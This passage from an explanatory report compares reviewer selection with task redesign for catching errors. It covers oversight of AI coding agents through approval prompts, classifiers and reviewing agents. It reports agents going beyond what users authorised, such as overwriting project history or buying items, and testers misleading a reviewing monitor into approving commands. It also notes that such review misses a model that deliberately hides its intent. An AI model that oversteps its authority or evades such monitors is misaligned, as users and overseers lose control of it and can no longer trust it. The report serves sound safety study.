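At present, Ana's and Ben's detection rates differ by only 4 points, so it hardly seems to matter who reviews a file. If the firm moves every file to the new display, the average detection rate rises from 62% to 70%, but the gap between Ana and Ben grows to 20 points. The variance in detection rates nearly triples, from 36 to 100, even though the firm has removed one source of variation, the choice of display. Lewontin used this kind of example to show that variance components don't separate causes.

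He allowed one exception: the present mix of people and environments doesn't matter if the differences between people are the same in every environment. But a hospital can't establish this just by finding little interaction in its own data, because reviewers who respond alike to today's narrow range of conditions may respond very differently to a new design.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between statistical effects and measurable factors. That distinction is another reason for caution, because a file's effect is only the difference between its average score and the overall average. The hospital can know that one file is 20 points harder than average without knowing whether the cause is the number of images, the time limit or the size of the bleed.

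### Reviewers who are alike because someone chose them

Lewontin noted that genetic variance can be small either because genes have little influence on the trait or because everyone carries the same versions of the genes that matter. Similarly, reviewers can be alike because an employer has already screened them, which is the range restriction described earlier.

Suppose the long-run detection rates of a hospital's applicants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the hospital hires the top fifth on an exam that measures this rate perfectly. Among the people it hires, the standard deviation is about 4.7 points, and reviewers account for about 2% of the variance, compared with 10% among all applicants. If a manager concluded from this that it hardly matters who does the reviewing and dropped the exam, average detection would fall by 14 points as untested recruits replaced the current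 staff.

Real exams are imperfect, so they narrow the differences less than a perfect one would. But the differences that matter for selection are always those among the people an employer could choose from, and data on current staff may greatly understate them.

### Comparing gains instead of shares

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, applies Lewontin's point to the choice between remedies. He measures the strength of a cause by comparing the outcome with what it would have been under a particular alternative, everything else being equal. In his invented example, a farmer's plants differ in height, and by the usual calculation fertiliser explains 36 times as much of the variation as breed. The farmer can improve either one:

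| Change | Gain in average height |
|---|---|
| Give slightly more plants the expensive fertiliser | 3 |
| Give half the plants the expensive fertiliser | 7.5 |
| Plant more of the best breed | 2.5 |
| Plant only the best breed | 5 |

If the farmer can afford to change the fertiliser or the breed, but not both, changing the breed is better, even though fertiliser explains far more of the variation.

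An employer can compare selection and redesign in the same way. Lewontin accepted that researchers can legitimately use variance components to predict how quickly selection will change a population. The standard formula for hiring works on similar lines:

gain from selection = validity of the test × average standard score of those chosen × spread of true detection rates

Validity is the correlation between people's test scores and their true, long-run detection rates. A standard score is how many standard deviations above the average applicant someone scores on the test. The spread is the standard deviation of applicants' true rates. If a test has a validity of 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average will have true rates that average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. The formula applies this to everyone the employer hires and converts the result into percentage points.

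Suppose true detection rates have a spread of 10 points and the employer hires the top fifth of applicants, whose average standard score is 1.40. A test with a validity of 0.3 then raises detection by 0.3 × 1.40 × 10 = 4.2 points, compared with hiring at random. A validity of 0.6 gives 8.4 points. If a redesign would add 10 points, it beats both. The next table changes one or two of these invented figures at a time:

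| Validity | Spread (points) | Applicants hired | Average standard score | Gain from selection | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 1.40 | 4.2 | Redesign |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 1.40 | 8.4 | Redesign |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 4.8 | Redesign |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 10.5 | Selection, narrowly |
| 0.3 | 17 | 1 in 5 | 1.40 | 7.1 | Redesign |
| 0.6 | 17 | 1 in 5 | 1.40 | 14.3 | Selection |

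The professional code reviewers had a spread of about 17 points after subtracting chance variation. With a spread of 10 and the weaker test, selection can't match redesign by attracting more applicants, since even hiring one in a hundred would gain only 8 points.

This calculation does not include the task component, so the gain from selecting reviewers is the same however much the files differ, as long as the spread between reviewers stays the same.

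The validity and the spread must refer to the same measure of performance. In the first hospital example, the test correlates at 0.5 with long-run detection rates, which have a spread of 10 points, but at only 0.20 with scores on a single file, which have a spread of about 24. Either pair gives a gain of about 7 points for the top fifth. Mixing the pairs would give 17 points (0.5 with 24) or under 3 (0.20 with 10).

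Cost can also change which remedy is better. Suppose testing an applicant costs $200 and the redesign costs $300,000. An employer that needs 20 reviewers can test 100 applicants for $20,000 and gain 8.4 points with the better test. The redesign would gain 1.6 points more for 15 times the price. An employer that needs 1,000 reviewers would have to spend $1 million on testing, so the redesign would be both cheaper and more effective. The cost of some redesigns, such as giving people more time per item, also rises with the number of reviewers.

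Selection takes effect slowly if it applies only to new staff. If a third of the reviewers leave each year, selection yields only 2.8 of the 8.4 points after the first year. A redesign reaches everyone as soon as the employer introduces it.

### When one remedy changes the value of the other

The gains from selection and redesign don't simply add up, because a new design can change how much people differ. *Multilevel models* gives an example from a test of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate. Twenty-five nurses did eight tasks on an old pump and on a new one, and repeated the series three times on each. They took about 28 seconds per task with the old pump and 16 with the new one, and all but one were faster with the new one.

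Nurses' average times had a standard deviation of 8.7 seconds with the old pump and about 1.5 seconds with the new one. By the formula, choosing the fastest fifth of nurses with a perfect test would have saved about 12 seconds per task on the old pump, roughly as much as the new pump saved for the average nurse, but would save only about 2 seconds on the new pump. The 12-second estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes a symmetrical spread and much of the spread on the old pump came from three nurses who had severe trouble with it. Their difficulties disappeared with the new pump, which may matter more than the average time saved, because a single error in this job can kill.

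Differences between nurses account for under 1% of the variance in times on the new pump. The nurses differ so little because the pump is well designed, but someone who saw only those data might take them as a reason to redesign it.

A redesign can also make a selection test less useful. Macnamara and Frank describe an experiment by Ackerman and Woltz in which people checked whether a pair of words appeared in a table. Practice weakened the correlation between perceptual speed and performance when the table stayed the same, but the correlation stayed high when the table kept changing. This suggests that testing reviewers for mental speed may help a firm less if its review rules rarely change than if it rewrites them every month. But in Ana and Ben's firm, the new display made the choice of reviewer more important.

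### Matching and combining reviewers

Person-by-task interaction is a reason to match reviewers to files instead, because the best reviewer for one file may be a poor choice for another. In the hospital example, the interaction had a standard deviation of 14 points. Suppose four reviewers are equally good overall and the hospital sends each file to whoever will do best on it. The best of four is typically about one standard deviation above average, so detection rises by about 15 points, and each reviewer still gets about a quarter of the files.

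The hospital would need to know everyone's strengths perfectly to gain that much. If its predictions correlated at 0.3 with the reviewers' real strengths, it would gain about 4 points. It also has to pick the reviewer before anyone knows what error a file contains, so it can use only strengths linked to something visible in advance, such as the part of the body in the scan. Those strengths must also last, and most of the pupils' strengths in the science experiments didn't.

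Having two people review each file can help even if neither has lasting strengths, because one can catch what the other missed in a moment of distraction. But a second reviewer adds less when both find the same cases hard, as professional inspectors often do, so this remedy is weaker if tasks explain most of the variance in errors. It also doubles the review hours, and if each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound items by mistake, the two together will flag 19%.

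### A study that could decide

An organisation could estimate all of these gains in one experiment. Every reviewer would see the same cases, some with seeded errors and some without, under both the old design and the new one. Half would start with the old design and half with the new, and they would switch after several weeks, so that they forget the cases. The participants would include people the organisation hasn't already screened, and everyone would take the proposed selection test first. Repeating some cases, as the pump study repeated its tasks, would separate reviewers' lasting strengths from one-off lapses.

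The cases should resemble the organisation's real workload. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's article, raises the question of whether an analysis of variance should weight all environments equally or by how often they occur. To predict how many real errors reviewers will miss, the organisation needs the actual mix of easy and hard cases. An even mix might be better for finding out where the new design helps.

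A mixed logistic model can then analyse every decision. It predicts the probability P that a reviewer flags a case:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × error + c × new + d × error × new + reviewer terms + case terms + reviewer-by-case terms

"Error" is 1 if the case contains an error and 0 otherwise, and "new" is 1 under the new design and 0 under the old. The first four terms describe the average reviewer and case. The other terms let reviewers differ in how readily they flag cases, how skilled they are and how they respond to the new design, and let cases differ in similar ways. The model pulls extreme estimates based on few decisions towards the average, so a lucky reviewer is less likely to look like an expert.

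The coefficient c shows whether the new design makes people readier to flag anything, and d shows whether it helps them tell errors from sound work. Leaving aside differences between reviewers and cases, two possible redesigns might produce these results:

| Design | Errors caught | Sound cases flagged | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 10% | | |
| New, clearer display | 70% | 10% | 0 | 0.44 |
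| New, warning to be careful | 70% | 15% | 0.46 | −0.02 |

With either redesign, reviewers catch 10 percentage points more of the errors, but the warning only makes them flag more of everything. An employer could still want that if missed errors do enough harm. The employer should convert the coefficients back into percentage points before comparing gains, because the same d of 0.44 would raise a detection rate of 95% by less than 2 points.

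The number of reviewers and cases depends on how precise the estimates have to be. Suppose the benefit of the redesign varies with a standard deviation of 8 points between reviewers and 20 points between cases, and the remaining scatter in a single comparison is 60 points. With R reviewers and C cases containing errors, the standard error of the average benefit is

√(8²/R + 20²/C + 60²/(R × C))

The next table expresses this as 95% margins. The last column shows how precisely the study could estimate a true spread of 10 points between reviewers. Random variation in each reviewer's score would widen these ranges.

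| Reviewers | Cases with errors | Margin on the redesign's benefit | Range for the reviewers' spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | ±8 points | 8 to 15 points |
| 80 | 40 | ±7 points | 9 to 12 points |
| 20 | 160 | ±5 points | 8 to 15 points |

Adding cases to a study mainly improves the estimate of redesign's benefit, while adding reviewers mainly improves the estimate of selection's benefit. In the smallest of these studies, a 10-point benefit from redesign would be indistinguishable from an 8.4-point benefit from selection.

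Dissanayake and colleagues suggest an interface that shows programmers which requirements the automatic checks have left untested, but their experiment did not compare designs. A crossed study of such an interface could point to any of several remedies:

| Result | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone catches more errors under the new design, with few extra false alarms | Redesign |
| The same reviewers do best on most cases under both designs, and the test identifies them | Selection |
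| The new design helps weak reviewers most and brings them close to the best | Redesign first, then check whether selection is still worthwhile |
| Reviewers have lasting strengths on recognisable kinds of case | Matching reviewers to cases |
| Reviewers miss different errors, with no lasting pattern | Two reviewers per case |
| Nearly everyone misses the same errors under both designs | Another redesign, or a safeguard other than human review |

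In the last row, the task would explain most of the variance, but the redesign the organisation had just tested would have failed. The organisation would need either a design that gives reviewers information they lack, such as a second camera angle or a test they hadn't thought to run, or an automatic check that doesn't depend on reviewers noticing the error.

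## Which changes to a review task reduce missed errors?

An organisation can redesign review by making errors easier to see, asking a narrower question, planting known errors, hiding the AI's answer at first, cutting the number of decisions, adding an AI critic or changing the job around the task. Researchers have usually tested one of these changes at a time, on different people and errors, so a bigger gain in one experiment doesn't mean the change would work better than the others elsewhere.

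### Make silent errors visible

In the silent-defect experiment, programmers could not finish a task while an automatic check was failing, so even a careless programmer had to address a defect that made a check fail. An employer can extend this protection to more defects by writing more of the requirements as automatic checks. For example, the billing program's test with a charge and an equal refund could run automatically.

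Many existing checks detect only crashes. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that an AI agent wrote and the defects in the agent's work. Forty appeared when the agent tried to build the software. Another 45 produced wrong output, a hang, corrupted data or a wrong picture, with no error message. To catch defects like these, a check has to specify the expected output and compare it with the actual output.

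The expected output also has to come from an independent source. One of the agent's defects made a program calculate the wrong position in a list. The code that stored data and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled out. Defects of this kind became visible only when the data reached code that the agent hadn't written, or when a check used a separately calculated value. An agent that writes both the program and its tests can easily make the same mistake in both.

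Some requirements are hard to turn into automatic checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines AI code repairs that pass tests but leave the code insecure. Two raters judged whether 35 suspected cases were real, partly real or false alarms, and they agreed on 28. If trained raters disagree about a fifth of cases, an automatic check will sometimes enforce a disputed standard.

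Where a check is missing, the interface can at least flag the gap, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest. Their participants had only a general warning about the checks and still missed most of the silent defects. One explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test capital letters, tried some, and found the defect. A specific list of untested requirements would direct every reviewer to tests like that one. But someone has to write the list, and if an agent writes it, it may leave out a requirement it has misunderstood.

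### Ask about a particular kind of error

A reviewer who is asked "is this all right?" must first decide what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of asking reviewers a narrower question. Their 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, all reviewed the same 160 lines of website registration code, which contained two security flaws. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

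| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 people out of 41 is 68%.)

Instructing reviewers to look for security flaws raised the detection rate from 12% to 54% across the two flaws, and the instruction took almost no effort to add. Braz and colleagues say it made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The detection rate itself rose about four and a half times. Adding a checklist did not reliably improve detection further, even though both checklists contained items that pointed to the two flaws.

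Asking reviewers a better question directs their attention but doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Reviewers who had no special instructions and missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Most of those who were told to look for security flaws and still missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience.

Reviewers told to look for security flaws still differed in how many they found. The published counts imply that 43 of the 117 found both flaws. Of those who found the logged password, 80% also found the use of MD5, compared with 48% of those who missed the password. The correlation between finding one flaw and finding the other is about 0.33, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.48. Braz and colleagues report little or no variance among reviewers, but they analysed each flaw separately, and with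 only one answer per person they could not see who was consistently good.

Reviewers looking for one kind of error will probably overlook others. Someone searching for security flaws might miss a rounding bug. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers had removed other known problems from the code. They also don't report a false-alarm rate, so part of the gain may come from reviewers objecting more readily. An instruction to look for flaws may also lead reviewers to expect some, but this effect may fade if they see the same instruction every day and usually find nothing. An employer could limit these problems by giving two reviewers different questions about the same work.

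### Plant known errors

When errors are rare, reviewers tend to want more evidence before reporting one. Planting known errors makes them more common. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software shows that the threat was artificial and whether the screener caught it. Supervisors also get a hit rate for each screener, which they could not calculate from real bombs because those are too rare.

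Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to make people less reluctant to report rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of searches with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a more suitable criterion for reporting a target through a stretch of searches with rare targets and no feedback. The newly trained airport officers in Wolfe's later study showed a similar pattern.

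Most of the benefit comes from a change of criterion, so false alarms rise as well. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 checks 10,000 items, of which 100 contain errors, and a burst of planted errors lowers her criterion (c) from 1 to 0.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 100) | 50 | 69 |
| Sound items flagged (of 9,900) | 225 | 661 |

She catches 19 more errors but raises 436 more false alarms, or about 23 for each extra error. That is worthwhile if the errors are bombs and a false alarm means opening a suitcase, but not if the errors are spelling mistakes and each false alarm takes a programmer an hour to investigate.

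Organisations that use AI agents can plant some errors without much risk. In Anthropic's approval experiment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it didn't run that command, because only the text had changed. Each tester saw one planted command and didn't know what the study was measuring, so the experiment tested attention without trying to improve it. An employer could plant commands regularly and tell reviewers straight away whether they had caught each one.

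Planted errors in finished work need more care, because any that nobody removes could reach customers. They also take up review time. If they all look alike, reviewers may learn to spot them without getting better at finding real errors. A set of crashes and obvious typos would be poor practice for finding silent defects.

### Have the reviewer judge first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to prevent this in a study of 199 people, who chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

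Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking, so here too the benefit of a redesign depends on who does the task. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, also report less overreliance with a milder approach, in which the AI gives only part of its explanation and leaves the person to work out the rest.

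Professionals who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may just become harder to persuade. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first took no extra time, but if the AI is usually right, reviewers' general reluctance to change their minds could cause more errors than it prevents.

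This approach suits work that a person can judge quickly alone, such as a scan or a student's answer. Having a programmer write a whole program before looking at the AI's version makes little sense, but the programmer could write down the correct results for a few awkward inputs before reading the code. Most failed reviews in the silent-defect experiment lacked a test of any specific requirement, so this might help, but it would need its own experiment.

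### Ask for fewer approvals

People who find approval prompts tiresome get rid of them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had let its coding agent run any command that began with "python".

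Both companies now have a second AI model make most of these decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. A classifier compares riskier actions with what the user asked for. Its fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reviews those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode has since become the default on every plan.

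In the experiment in which human testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, while the testers' rate fell. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, and people may take more care when they are.

In an earlier evaluation, the classifier did less well on 52 real actions, collected by Anthropic, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges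 that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The systems could also have flagged milder cases in one mode than in the other.

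Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's version. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what it can damage, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. They illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
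| Reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and the coding agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and the coding agent asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The reviewing agent caught 90% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It can't catch harmful actions inside the sandbox, because it never sees them.

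Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't necessarily improve decisions about those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide on every action. For another group, a model allowed eight safe actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the instructions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

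| Design | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Time spent on prompts and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. The group that reviewed each action individually approved 40% of the same actions. Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, so the groups may have differed a little from the start.

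More surprisingly, the model-screened group blocked no more than the group that saw everything. Screening had raised the share of bad actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, which should have made people readier to refuse. The session took about 11 minutes on average, so fatigue had little time to build up and screening had little fatigue to reduce. Some approvals may also have been preferences rather than mistakes. For example, 88% of the people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

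Yan's screening model also differed from the ones at Anthropic and OpenAI in that it sent every bad action to a person, who then often approved it. The companies' systems block the action themselves, so their protection depends much less on how well a tired user reads a prompt.

### Add an AI critic

An AI critic points out possible errors and leaves the decision to the reviewer. In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written criticism. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested a critic on computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary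 ones, so their main contribution was to filter out its false alarms.

The kind of help reviewers get also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who used an AI assistant to check facts in AI output. They relied on the assistant too much when it gave its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A critic for the billing program might therefore help more by showing the result of a refund than by reporting that the program is wrong.

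Once the critic is much better than the reviewer, the reviewer may add very little. Anthropic's approval experiment makes it possible to work this out, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. They tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, just as professional inspectors tend to miss the same cases as each other. More attentive reviewers might add more, but only if they notice things the classifier misses.

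A weak reviewer can lower the performance of a strong AI system. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. When the AI alone did better than the person alone, the pair did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI, and when the person was better, the pair beat the person by about the same amount. These experiments covered many kinds of task, so the figures don't apply directly to catching errors, but they suggest that an employer should compare the critic alone with the critic and reviewer together before assuming that adding the reviewer is safer.

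Designers also have to decide how many false alarms to accept from a critic. Anthropic reports this trade-off for the two stages of its classifier:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need checking, and 10 of them overstep. The fast filter alone would stop about nine of the 10, along with 849 harmless actions. A person reviewing those 858 alarms would again be watching for rare errors. Both stages together would stop about eight of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions. A person could examine each of those 48 alarms properly, but about two bad actions would go through without review.

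A plausible explanation can also mislead critics. Anthropic removes the coding agent's comments before the classifier judges an action, because the agent's reasons could sway the decision. When Anthropic left in the comments and the results of the agent's commands, the classifier did worse on the overstepping cases. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewing agent into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that this kind of review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides what it intends to do.

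Even so, critics may become hard to avoid. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. It recommends automated code review as one of several safeguards, which also include monitoring the model's reasoning and actions. Where agents produce that much code, people without a critic's report would often not read it closely at all.

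### Change the hours, the feedback and the job

Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's laboratory, but schedule changes don't always help at work. The largest test was in British breast screening, where two people read each set of X-rays. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second reader read some batches in the opposite order, so that the two readers wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same cases. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one.

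The difference is negligible, and the trial was large enough to detect a small one. Either these professionals' performance declined little during a batch, or the second reader made up for the decline regardless of the order. A typical batch contained only 35 cases, so the result is weak evidence about someone who watches a log for four hours. Still, it suggests that an employer should check its own data for a decline before reorganising shifts to prevent one.

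A reason to try harder can also restore attention. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, describe a 2015 experiment in which people learned, late in a long task, that doing well would shorten the time remaining. Their accuracy returned to about its starting level. Part of a decline in accuracy may therefore come from having no reason to keep trying, though the result doesn't mean people can concentrate indefinitely. Oversight jobs often provide no such reason, because good reviewers rarely learn what they prevented.

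Work design theory, a branch of organisational psychology, holds that people work better when a job is stimulating, lets them become good at it, gives them some control, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Faas and colleagues drew on workshops with people who checked AI-marked student answers to derive twelve recommendations for oversight interfaces that follow these principles.

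The first long trial had mixed results. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and commented on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Their doubt was mostly justified, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect the assistant.

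After two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments once to revise the assistant's instructions. All but one of the tutors then rated their sense of mastery higher. They liked choosing which conversations to read and sharing odd ones. However, all but one rated the work's connection with other people the same or lower. They also still doubted that their reviews mattered, which interface changes can't fix if nobody acts on what reviewers report.

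These ratings are only suggestive, because the study had eight tutors and no comparison group, and exams were approaching. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. A filter that lets people pick the interesting conversations could make the job more pleasant but leave dull conversations with serious errors unread. An employer that tries such changes should plant known errors before and after each change to tell whether happier reviewers also miss fewer errors.

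The death of Elaine Herzberg shows what can happen when an employer leaves a dull monitoring job to one person's self-discipline. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

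The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators too little and lacking measures against complacency, and traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The Board listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not sufficiently oversee tests of self-driving cars.

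Uber's design left almost everything to the operator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It warned the operator only a fraction of a second before the crash. Uber had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second after recognising an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

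After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began using cameras to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also removed the one-second delay, kept the factory-fitted braking switched on and set up a formal safety management system. If Uber had only replaced the operator, the next one would have had the same silent display and the same long, uneventful drives. Fatal crashes are too rare to show how much each change helped, but Uber could now measure every day how often its operators looked away from the road.

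## When does it pay to select or train reviewers?

Uber's operator would have recognised a pedestrian if she had been watching the road, so a better warning or a second crew member could have helped her. Other reviewers look at an error and don't recognise it. In the security-review experiment, some programmers said they missed the outdated method MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience, so displaying the same line of code more clearly would not have helped them.

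### The competence floor

Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, self-control, the intention to reduce risk and "epistemic access". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the effects of stepping in to choose an action that helps. Reviewers can have it while still being unsure about a good deal, but some jobs require knowledge of social or cultural norms as well as of the technology.

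A simple model shows why this knowledge sets a floor. A reviewer catches an error only by noticing the relevant detail and then recognising it as wrong, so the detection rate is the product of the two probabilities. In this invented example, a new display raises the chance of noticing from 60% to 90%:

| Reviewer | Errors caught, old display | Errors caught, new display |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises 95% of errors noticed | 57% | 86% |
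| Recognises 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Recognises none | 0% | 0% |

The new display adds 29 points for the most knowledgeable reviewer and 15 for the middle one. Teaching the middle reviewer what the most knowledgeable one knows would add 27 points with the old display and about 40 with the new one, so in this case the new display and the training each make the other more valuable.

Some interfaces reduce the minimum knowledge a reviewer needs by providing it on screen, such as a warning that MD5 is unsafe. But someone must anticipate the error to write the warning.

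An employer can find out whether to improve the task or address the reviewer's ability by pointing to an error the reviewer missed and asking what is wrong with it. If the reviewer can explain the error, the task probably needs improving. Otherwise, the reviewer needs training or a different job.

### How well do hiring methods work?

For two decades, employers relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that hiring methods are considerably less valid than researchers had thought.

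The dispute is about range restriction. When employers hire people for their high test scores, staff's scores are less spread out than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers therefore correct the correlation upwards. If it is 0.30 among staff and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the standard correction gives 0.43. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired using that test. These employees' scores were usually spread nearly as widely as applicants' scores, so a large correction overstated how well the test predicted performance.

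Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the old and new estimates side by side in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column below applies the earlier gain formula to the new estimates. It assumes that the employer hires the top fifth of applicants and that true detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Lower in one setting in ten than | Gain in detection (points) |
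|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 5.9 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 5.6 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 2.7 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 1.0 |

A later update lowered the figure for mental ability to 0.23. Job-specific methods generally have higher validity than broad measures of ability or personality. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies a lot between settings, so job knowledge tests and work samples are safer choices for an employer that can't check its own results. Combining methods also helps. Across combinations of one to five common predictors, the average validity was 0.47.

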